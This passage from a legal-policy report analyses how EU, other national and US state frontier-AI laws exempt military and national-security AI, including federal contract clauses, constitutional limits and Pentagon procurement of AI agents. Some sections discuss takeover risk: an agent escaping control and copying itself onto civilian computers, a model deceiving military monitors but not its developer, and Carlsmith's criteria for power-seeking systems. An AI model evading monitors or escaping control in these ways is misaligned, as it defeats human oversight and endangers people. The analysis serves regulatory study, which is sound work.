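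If the ministry trains the model itself, the Act probably does not cover the model. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a public authority can count as a model's provider only if it places the model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines a related case, companies that use their own models only in-house. One argument for covering them is that a developer may build its model into a system and put that system into service, which could create duties for the model as well. This argument is weak for an army, because a system used only for military purposes is itself exempt.

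The duties on models are also limited to general-purpose models supplied in the EU. They don't cover a model that only recognizes tanks, whoever trains it. If an American company trained a version of a general-purpose model for the Pentagon alone and never supplied it in Europe, EU law would not cover that version.

### Who decides what counts as national security?

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has limited governments' use of national security as a justification mainly in cases about data retention, in which states made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court described national security as protecting a country from activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilize its fundamental structures. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it allowed states to order companies to keep everyone's data only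 when they faced a threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", and only for a limited time.

The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that Article 2(3) conflicts with the case law of the EU Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature*, the court held that security measures fall outside EU law only when the state acts alone. EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. Article 2(3) exempts private companies along with public agencies, without making this distinction. Vogiatzoglou reasons that the court's case law on the treaties outranks the AI Act, so a future ruling could narrow the exemption.

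The best reply is that in the data retention cases, governments were trying to escape EU laws that already covered the companies involved, whereas the EU's own lawmakers set the scope of the AI Act. Constantino and van der Linden take *La Quadrature* to show that the EU treaty did not require the exemption, but this does not show that the treaty forbids it. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, want campaigners to use the rulings in court, but they treat it as an open question whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI.

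The case law therefore seems more likely to limit what a government can call national security than to remove the exemption. In the drone example, a general worry about illegal crossings looks like public security, which the Act covers. A specific warning that attackers plan to cross next week might qualify as national security. A judge reviewing the flights afterward could apply that test, but it is of little use to a manufacturer who must decide before the sale whether to comply.

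Governments sometimes stretch the term "national security". Spain cited it when refusing to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. In 2025, seven years after the campaign group Civio asked for the code, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide access. The dispute began before the AI Act existed, but it suggests that courts will reject weak national security claims, though slowly.

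National law can also fill part of the gap. Constantino and van der Linden note that Dutch statute requires the country's intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, much as the AI Act would. They are less confident about countries whose intelligence agencies have a record of questionable practices. Vogiatzoglou adds that few companies may find it profitable to build a separate system just to avoid the Act, because those that also sell to the police have to comply anyway.

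These safeguards mostly protect people from surveillance and unfair decisions. Even if the court narrowed the exemption, the systems brought back under the Act would mainly have to meet the rules for high-risk uses, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Neither those rules nor data protection law would require armies to test whether a capable model might evade their control. Whether the exemption covers general-purpose models matters more for that risk than how a court defines national security.

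### How other laws draw the line

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions comparable to the EU's across its sample. The survey itself excluded defense and national security, partly because governments often regulate these fields through unpublished documents, so an outsider who finds no rules cannot tell whether secret ones exist.

Some laws exempt AI based on its purpose, some based on who controls it, and some exclude defense as a whole. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI need no military exemption because they apply only to services for the public.

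| Law | What it leaves out | How it draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes | Purpose |
| Council of Europe AI convention | National defense; also national security activities, which must still respect international law | Subject matter for defense, purpose for national security |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used only for defense or national security, as specified by presidential decree | Purpose |
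| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services that are not offered to the public in mainland China | Audience |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (a bill that lapsed in 2025) | Anything under the direction or control of the defense minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies | Actor |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence", whether or not a particular system also has a civilian purpose. The exemption for national security is narrower. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must be consistent with human rights law and respect democratic institutions. A December 2023 draft, which Constantino and van der Linden discuss, would have exempted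 only "essential" national security interests, but the final text dropped that word. Vogiatzoglou finds the final national security exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption of this kind.

An exemption based on purpose can change as a system moves from one use to another, but people may dispute what the purpose is. South Korea reduces this uncertainty by letting the government specify the exempt AI by decree, which also lets the government decide how much of its own AI the law covers. The Chinese measures can exclude an army's internal model without anyone having to cite security. They still apply if a company offers the same model to the public, much as the EU's duties on models do.

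Canada's approach would have been the easiest to apply, since it is usually clear who controls a system. But it would have exempted a defense ministry's recruitment software along with its targeting tools. The borrowed drones would have stayed exempt if the army kept control of them while helping the border police, but not if the police took control.

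## What US state frontier-AI laws say about federal and defense work

None of the three US state laws on frontier models has a clause exempting military AI, but all three have a federal exception in their definition of catastrophic risk, on which most of a developer's duties depend. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the definition excludes a foreseeable and material risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The same words appear in New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

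These laws count a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. An air strike that officers plan with a chatbot's help would not qualify, even without the exception. But some federal laboratories routinely design nuclear weapons, and a military AI agent might one day attack an enemy's power grid by itself. Without the exception, a company that supplied a model for either job would have to treat its customer's mission as a catastrophic risk.

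The outcome is less clear if a model escapes control while the government is using it lawfully. Suppose a military agent copies itself onto civilian computers and disrupts several hospitals, killing 60 people. The developer could argue that the risk came from running the agent, which was a lawful federal activity. The state could reply that an agent that disobeys its orders is no longer carrying out the government's activity. The wording doesn't settle the question, but the state's reading seems better because the definition of catastrophic risk includes evading the control of a "user" and doesn't say that the user must be private.

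The exception does not cover unlawful federal activity. But to rely on that limit, a state attorney general might have to convince a court that a federal agency had broken the law, perhaps without seeing the classified evidence.

### Incidents that companies must still report

Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. One is loss of control of a frontier model, and the other is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration. A developer must report either if it causes even one death or bodily injury. If an agent running a crane at an ammunition depot ignored a command to stop and broke a soldier's arm, the developer would have to report it even though its customer was the army. The developer might still argue that this was an ordinary malfunction, since none of the three laws defines "loss of control".

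The federal exception does affect the other two kinds: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model's deception of its developer, which counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Apart from the federal exception, the deception clause also fits classified networks badly because it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's own controls or monitoring. On a network that the Pentagon runs, the military may do much of the monitoring. If a model deceived the military's monitors but not the developer, the developer would have nothing to report under this clause. The same gap exists when a bank runs a model on its own servers. This gap may matter more for takeover risk than the federal exception does, because deception could be the best early warning, and deleting the exception would not bring such deception within the law.

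### Federal contracts and secrecy

Section 5(d) of SB 53 suspends the act "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. A contract that demands fast delivery does not strictly conflict with the act, because the company can still publish a safety report. But a term that forbids the company to tell outsiders about failures would conflict with incident reporting, so the Pentagon and a supplier could remove that duty by agreement.

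The contract must also be with the developer. If the Pentagon gets a model through another company, such as Palantir, a secrecy term in Palantir's contract does not literally meet the requirement.

The New York and Illinois laws have no such clause, so a developer's contract does not by itself exempt it from them. Under Section 5(e), SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. The same would be true in all three states without that provision, and the Constitution may limit state power over federal work in other ways too.

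All three states let companies redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This makes strict conflicts rarer, because a company can usually publish something.

The right to redact does not cover incident reports, which companies send to state officials and which are exempt from public records laws. But these reports mainly need the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, so a company could sometimes write one without classified details, unless the fact that the incident happened was secret.

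California's Office of Emergency Services may also accept compliance with a federal reporting system that is at least as strict as the state's, even if California receives no reports through it. A future federal rule could therefore let developers satisfy California law while reporting military incidents only to the federal government. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal system only if it also required independent audits.

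### Three models under the state laws

The table shows how the duties would apply to three models. In the first two cases, the developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the third, federal employees train the model.

| Duty | Public model also sold to the Pentagon | Variant made only for a classified network | Federal laboratory's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Applies, except to risks from lawful federal activity | Applies, with the same exception | Almost certainly does not apply |
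| Transparency report | Applies at public release | Applies if the variant is new or substantially modified; the company may redact it | Probably does not apply |
| Incident report | Applies, unless a federal contract conflicts with it in California | Applies, with the same limit in California | Probably does not apply |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Applies to the company's own use | Applies to the company's own use | Almost certainly does not apply |
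| Illinois audit from 2028 | Applies | Applies, but the auditor may not be able to see classified material | Does not apply |

When a company sells the Pentagon a model it has also released to the public, the sale changes few of the company's duties under state frontier-AI laws. Selling the same version to another customer does not require a second transparency report. The company's summaries of internal risks cover only its own use of its models, not the Pentagon's. Because of the federal exception, the company also does not have to assess what might go wrong when the military lawfully connects the model to military tools and data.

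Under all three laws, a company deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. The definition doesn't exclude government customers, so a company can deploy a model that the public never sees, such as a variant made only for a classified network. Giving the Pentagon a model mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, and Illinois also excludes research. A long military trial could therefore take place before the company has any duty to publish a report.

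If the variant is an altered version of an existing model, the company must publish a new report only if the changes are substantial, which it decides using the process described in its own framework. The report would have to include the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and summaries of the company's risk assessments. National security redactions could remove much of this. If the contract made the variant's existence secret, section 5(d) would probably remove California's requirement to publish the report.

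New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not apply to a variant built in California for servers in Virginia.

The framework still covers some risks, however secret the variant is. If foreign spies stole its weights and used them to help make a biological weapon, that would not be lawful activity of the US federal government, so the company would still have to describe how it assesses such risks and protects unreleased weights.

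In Illinois, SB 315's framework and annual audit requirements both start on January 1, 2028. The auditor checks the framework, transparency reports and internal-risk summaries, but the law does not require the audit to cover incident reporting. For national security reasons, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes. An auditor without a security clearance might still have to assess a classified variant from the company's unclassified records.

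The duties are much weaker if someone other than the original developer makes the variant. On the most natural reading of SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train the model. A defense contractor that retrained another company's model with far less computing would not qualify. The original company would not be deploying the altered version, so apparently nobody would owe a transparency report on it.

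A small defense company that trained its own frontier model would have to provide a short transparency report and incident reports. But the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, apart from some smaller charges in New York and Illinois for failing to register.

All three laws cover a federal laboratory that trains a frontier model only if the laboratory is a "person", the word each law uses to define a frontier developer. New York and Illinois define "person" with a list of private bodies ending in "any other nongovernmental organization", which rules out a federal agency. California's SB 53 does not define the word, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, so SB 53 probably leaves out federal agencies too.

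Even if California's law covered federal agencies, an agency funded by Congress would be unlikely to have $500 million in "gross revenues". Below that threshold, it would have only the duties of a small developer, and California could not fine it for ignoring them.

However, private contractors run most of the national laboratories. Such a contractor is a nongovernmental organization, so it could be a frontier developer in all three states if it trained the model itself. Whether it was a large frontier developer might depend on whether the government's payments for running the laboratory counted as revenue. In California, the contractor could rely on section 5(d) wherever its federal contract conflicted with the act. In New York and Illinois, it would have to rely on federal law or argue that its training of the model was really the government's work and so fell under the exception for federal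 activity.

### Why legislators added the exceptions

Legislators added the exception for federal activity to SB 53 late, as part of a political compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists it among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill or wanted it amended.

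The committee's list includes no separate reason for the federal exception. One likely reason is that the definition would otherwise have covered some lawful work on nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Companies doing such work for the government would be unlikely to want to publish plans for preventing it.

SB 53's contract clause comes from *SB 1047*, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 did not exclude federal activity from the harms it covered. It suspended a developer's main duties where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, but stated that those duties still applied to any use outside the contract, even if a federal agency had already trained or used the model. SB 53 has no such statement. Its phrase "to the extent" probably has the same effect, though a company now has slightly more room to argue that a defense contract also affects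 its duties for the civilian version of a model.

SB 1047 would also have covered companies that retrained another developer's model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A contractor that did that much retraining on a classified variant would have counted as a developer. The bill's definition of "person" explicitly excluded government agencies, in almost the same words that New York and Illinois now use, but California left that exclusion out of SB 53.

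Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but not because it touched on national security. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's "potential national security implications". He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

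New York and Illinois probably took the federal exception from California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same "core regulatory template". California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition of catastrophic risk is not on that list, so the department does not have to reconsider the exception in its annual review.

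The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so neither state can have enforced its law yet. California's has been in force since January 2026, but the public has little way of knowing whether any company has reported an incident involving a military customer. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of incidents. It will combine and anonymize the reports and must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

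## How far US states could regulate defense AI under the Constitution

SB 53, California's frontier-AI law, has an exception for lawful federal activity and a clause that lets federal contracts override the law. Without these two provisions, it would apply to defense contractors on the same terms as to everyone else. The Constitution would still prevent California from regulating the Pentagon's own operations, but it protects the Pentagon's suppliers much less.

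The Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over state law, which limits how far states can regulate defense AI. *Within Bounds* (2026), by the law professor David Rubenstein, describes three of these limits. Preemption displaces state laws that conflict with federal law. Intergovernmental immunity stops states from regulating the federal government directly, or from discriminating against it or those it deals with. The government contractor defense can protect a company from liability for doing what the government told it to do.

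### Three limits on state power

In a preemption case, a court asks whether the state law conflicts with federal law. The clearest conflict is when a company cannot obey both. Courts can also find a conflict when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal law, or when Congress has taken over a whole field of regulation. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), Arkansas required a federal construction contractor to get a state license. The Supreme Court ruled against the state because federal officials had already judged the company fit for the job. Congress has not passed a law on frontier-AI safety, so SB 53 has few federal rules to conflict with, mainly those on procurement and secrecy.

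The leading recent case on intergovernmental immunity is *United States v. Washington* (2022). Washington State had made it easier for sick workers to claim compensation, but only if they worked for federal contractors at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because it singled out the federal government for extra costs. A state that only deleted the exceptions from a general frontier-AI law would avoid this problem, but one that wrote a separate law for defense AI suppliers might not.

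Neutral state rules have often survived constitutional challenges, even in wartime. During the Second World War, Pennsylvania applied its milk-price rules to a company that supplied soldiers on a military base. The company argued that only Congress can raise and support armies. In *Penn Dairies* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the rules because Congress had not exempted military suppliers from them.

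The law is not completely settled, though. *State Regulation of Federal Contractors* (Rubenstein 2020) points out that the justices split 4-4 in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990) on whether a neutral rule must satisfy intergovernmental immunity as well as preemption. The Court let the state require companies that shipped liquor to military bases to report their shipments and label the bottles, but partly because the Constitution gives states special power over alcohol.

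The contractor defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, a design the military's contract required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier has a defense if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers. According to the Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the defense generally does not cover a stock product or a flaw the specifications did not address.

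A commercial model that the Pentagon buys unchanged looks like a stock product. If the company removes certain refusals at the Pentagon's request, the model is closer to the helicopter. Even then, the company would need to have warned the Pentagon about the dangers it knew of, which gives it a reason to disclose them.

### Hencely v. Fluor

On Veterans Day 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb walked toward a race at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan, wearing a suicide vest. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb set off the bomb. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and brain injuries, and the Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

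Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. The military wanted contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and it had approved Nayeb despite knowing about his past involvement with the Taliban. But Fluor was responsible for supervising him, and the Army found that Fluor's failure to do so was the main contributing factor in the attack. Nayeb had checked out tools that he did not need for his job and used them to make the bomb. On the day of the attack, he went undetected for nearly an hour.

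Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the suit under a doctrine called "battlefield preemption". The doctrine barred any state-law injury claim over a contractor's part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military. The court inferred it from a federal statute that preserves the government's own immunity for wartime combat.

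On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that doctrine by 6 votes to 3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that neither the Constitution nor any statute supported it, since the statute on combat protects the government and not its contractors. *Boyle* did not help Fluor either, because it covers conduct that the government directed. Federal law therefore did not bar a suit over conduct that the government had "neither ordered nor authorized". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor owed Hencely anything.

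Fluor and the Trump administration had also argued that the federal government's war powers alone bar such suits. Thomas answered with an 1804 case in which the Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship on the navy secretary's orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. Congress can still protect contractors by statute, as it has done for companies that carry out atomic weapons tests.

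Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Alito argued that the Constitution gives only the federal government the power to wage war, so states may not interfere with it through injury suits. Fluor planned to blame the military for the bombing, so a jury might have to judge the decision to let Nayeb onto the base. Lawyers could question commanders and demand sensitive documents, and contractors in future wars might weigh their orders against what a jury might later decide. The majority replied that, according to the Fourth Circuit, Hencely's claims did not require a court to judge military decisions.

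The ruling also undoes similar doctrines in other appeals courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026). Congress could restore them by passing a law.

For AI suppliers, *Hencely* matters most when a model does something the Pentagon did not ask for. If a military logistics agent caused a warehouse fire because of a flaw in the commercial model, an injured civilian could probably sue the developer despite the military setting. The company would have a much better defense if the fire happened because it had removed a safeguard to meet the Pentagon's detailed specifications.

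*Hencely* does not decide whether a state can make a company publish a safety plan or report an incident. The case concerned compensation for an injury, whereas a disclosure law imposes duties before anyone sues and often before anyone gets hurt. But part of the Supreme Court's reasoning also applies to disclosure laws. The Court stated that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states can regulate federal contractors "on the same terms as any private company", and it relied on *Penn Dairies*, a case about regulation. However, while Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law, an AI company under federal orders to keep an incident secret might not be able to obey both those orders and California law.

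### Four duties a state might impose

A state requirement to publish a safety framework would probably survive a challenge, because it would apply to every large frontier developer, whoever its customers were, and would govern the company's procedures, not the military's. Without the federal exception, the company would also have to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from military use, such as an agent escaping the military's control. It could still redact classified details, as it can now. The state would go too far if it made the Pentagon follow the framework. Requiring state approval before the company could deliver a model would also be legally risky, since that would resemble the license in *Leslie Miller*.

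A state duty to report AI incidents is harder to apply to classified networks. The duty applies equally to defense and civilian work, but an employee might commit a federal crime by telling a state official who lacks clearance how an AI agent failed on such a network. State law would have to yield to federal law, at least for the classified details, though the company might still be able to file a short report without them.

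The Pentagon could create a further obstacle by writing contract terms that restrict access to the logs from its network. Rubenstein cites a 2020 case in which a federal court in Connecticut held that the state's demand for documents from companies that manage federal student loans violated both a federal privacy law and the terms of the companies' federal contracts. Repealing SB 53's contract clause might therefore change less than it seems to, because a company could make a similar argument under *Boyle*. That argument would be weaker for unclassified information, since *Hencely* requires preemption to have a basis in the Constitution or a statute. Rubenstein doubts that a contract should be able to override state law.

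A state could probably require an outside audit of a company's own records, offices and tests. States can already require health inspections at private immigration detention centers, according to Rubenstein. But ordering the Pentagon to let an auditor onto its network would directly regulate the federal government, and only the federal government can give the auditor a security clearance. A state could instead require auditors to list what they could not examine. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, has a similar rule for the organizations that would assess the largest developers.

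A state ban on a particular military use of AI would almost certainly fail. California cannot forbid the Army to let AI choose targets, and it probably could not forbid companies to supply AI for that purpose either. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit struck down California's ban on private immigration detention because federal authorities relied on privately run facilities. In *CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025), the Third Circuit struck down a similar New Jersey law, partly because the federal government was the only buyer of the service.

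Both rulings drew sharp dissents, and Rubenstein thinks such decisions stretch intergovernmental immunity too far, because the Supreme Court generally allows neutral laws that burden the government indirectly. A state that banned a specific military use could not rely on that criticism, because its ban would not be neutral. A state could try a general rule requiring a person to approve any use of lethal force by an AI system. That rule would be neutral as written, but a state that applied it to weapons in combat would be deciding how the Army fights.

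States have more freedom over their own institutions and money. In *McHenry County v. Raoul* (2022), the Seventh Circuit upheld an Illinois law that stopped state and local bodies from contracting to detain people for federal immigration authorities. By the same logic, a state could probably keep its public universities out of some military AI work. Refusing to buy software from companies that supply the Pentagon would be legally riskier. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that restricted buying from companies that did business with Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions.

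### How secrecy could block enforcement

Even when a duty is valid, the state has to prove that a company broke it. Suppose a state attorney general hears that a developer failed to report a loss of control on a military network, and sues for the penalty. The evidence would include system logs, the contract and testimony from employees with security clearances. The federal government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

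The modern state secrets privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when a B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment.

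Some cases cannot go ahead without the secret evidence. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because a full trial would have exposed secrets. A similar outcome in the attorney general's case would leave the developer unpunished even if it had broken the law.

The government does not use the state secrets privilege lightly. Alito's dissent in *Hencely* quotes an earlier description of it as "the option of last resort", though the government had not ruled out using it in that case. But the head of the department concerned is the one who claims it, so the Pentagon could object to evidence about a failure of its own AI. A judge can reject the claim, but *Reynolds* suggests that judges may defer to the military.

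More often, the state might never learn of the incident. If the details are classified, employees may be legally allowed to report them outside the company only to a federal authority. The developer may also not want to dispute disclosure with a customer that has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

All of this applies only if the state laws remain in force, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to displace many of them. Congress had earlier declined to do so when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

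On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told federal agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that an executive order cannot itself preempt state law. A leaked draft of the order criticized SB 53 by name. The final order did not, but Bullock still thought the law would probably become a target.

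Bullock expected the lawsuits to be hard to win. One planned argument was that state AI laws place an excessive burden on interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court mostly confined such challenges to laws that favor a state's own businesses. The threat to funding may work better, especially in smaller states with limited budgets, since California and New York can more easily afford to lose the money.

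The White House followed with a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It wanted to keep states from regulating how companies develop AI, on the grounds that this work crosses state lines and affects the country's security and its relations with other countries, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would still let states enforce general laws that protect children.

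The Justice Department has gone to court over AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota, neither of which concerns the safety of frontier models. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In August, the department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

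Congress has much more power to displace state law than the president does. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed in July 2026, would create federal duties for frontier developers and stop states from imposing their own requirements for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the act targets. The July bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. It would therefore put the exception in those states' laws into federal law and probably stop any state from removing it.

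In other ways, the bill would reach further into military work than the state laws do. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce, who could hold a security clearance, so secrecy would be less of an obstacle than it is for a state official.

In November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version that calls for "floor preemption". This would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. A state could then argue that a frontier-AI law without a federal exception was more protective, although the constitutional limits would still apply. It is unclear who would decide which laws count as more protective.

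Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to remain after the elections but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A new version would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

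## Whether military uses of AI involve general, autonomous agents

The takeover risk from uncovered programs depends on what kind of AI armed forces use, because most AI systems could never take over anything. Carlsmith applies the takeover argument only to systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some task that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals. They also have strategic awareness, meaning they model the world well enough to predict what would happen if they gained more computing power or tried to stop people from switching them off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves well but lacks strategic awareness because it models nothing beyond the board.

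A system that could only answer questions would find it hard to take power unless people followed its advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore treats a system's deployment setting as a condition for losing control of it, separate from its capabilities, and notes that experts disagree about which capabilities would be enough.

The properties to look for in military AI are broad competence, long-term planning, freedom to act without approval, and access to resources or weapons. Armed forces differ most from other users on access, because a military might deliberately connect an agent to weapons, while a civilian agent that sought power would have to steal them or trick people into using them.

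### Malfunction without takeover

A heat-seeking missile steers itself after launch without anyone approving its movements, but it can only pick out a hot object and fly toward it, and its task ends with the flight. It can still kill hundreds of people if it locks onto an airliner. An image classifier only sorts pictures into categories and can't move anything, but if it labels buses as troop carriers and officers trust the labels, the same error could kill people in one strike after another.

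A military classifier can kill many people by mistake, but it does nothing to keep itself running. Once someone notices the mistake and switches it off, it stays off. Carlsmith compares ordinary technical failures to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid the cleanup. A capable agent with the wrong goals might hide its mistakes or copy itself elsewhere before anyone switched it off.

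Classifiers and agents also need different precautions. Testing a classifier on realistic pictures should expose most of its errors, but an agent that behaved well only during tests would pass them. The documented problems with Israel's targeting tools are malfunctions, which are a good reason to regulate the tools but provide little evidence about takeover risk.

### What the US military has bought and plans to build

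The Pentagon's plans include AI agents as well as narrower systems such as missile seekers and classifiers. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another project, Enterprise Agents, covers office work.

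The other five projects are GenAI.mil, a contest to find new ways of fighting with AI, a simulation program, an effort to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and a project on deterrence. Hegseth gave all seven projects six months to produce a first demonstration. The memo also has a classified annex with further projects.

Hegseth also ordered the department to give its users the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If the department meets that deadline, the military will have general-purpose agents about a month after civilians do, without having to develop its own.

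The department began buying frontier AI in 2025, when it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Anthropic's Claude was the first of their models used for classified work, through a partnership with Palantir. In May 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, the department announced agreements with eight other companies for classified networks. Some of the eight, such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, mainly supply infrastructure, so the agreements do not provide eight competing models.

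DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had permission to run their products on those networks. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, still described the spread of frontier models to secret and top secret networks as a future step for the department, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

Mazol said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when President Trump's second term began. By September 2026, he said, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. That total seems inconsistent with the weekly figure of more than 2 million that Graham reported. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported that the portal already had almost 1.7 million users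 at the start of July.

The number of agents is uncertain. In April, officials said that staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. About a week later, the War Department put the number at "hundreds of thousands" when it announced the classified-network agreements. Neither figure shows how many can act without a person's approval.

Many of these agents may be simple. ChatGPT Mil, which was added to the portal after those counts, lets staff make custom versions of the chatbot for repetitive work. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. A tool like this uses a broadly capable model but has little freedom to act, so the number of agents is a poor measure of autonomy.

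The memo, the agreements and the user figures come from the department or its officials. Officials describe the purposes of classified work only in general terms, such as combining data and helping people make decisions. The department's AI office, the CDAO, describes Maven as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to Harper. Object detection is a narrow task, but Emil Michael's remark that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT shows that they also have general language models.

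The public knows much less about what those language models do in intelligence and targeting. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and decision support. Press reports traced the Anthropic dispute partly to disagreement over whether and how the military had used Claude in certain operations. These accounts suggest that militaries have used language models close to combat, but not that the models have chosen targets or acted on their own.

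| System | Broad competence | Long-term planning | Freedom to act | Access to resources or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile | No | No | During one flight | Its own warhead |
| Maven's object detection | No | No | No | Indirect, if people act on what it detects |
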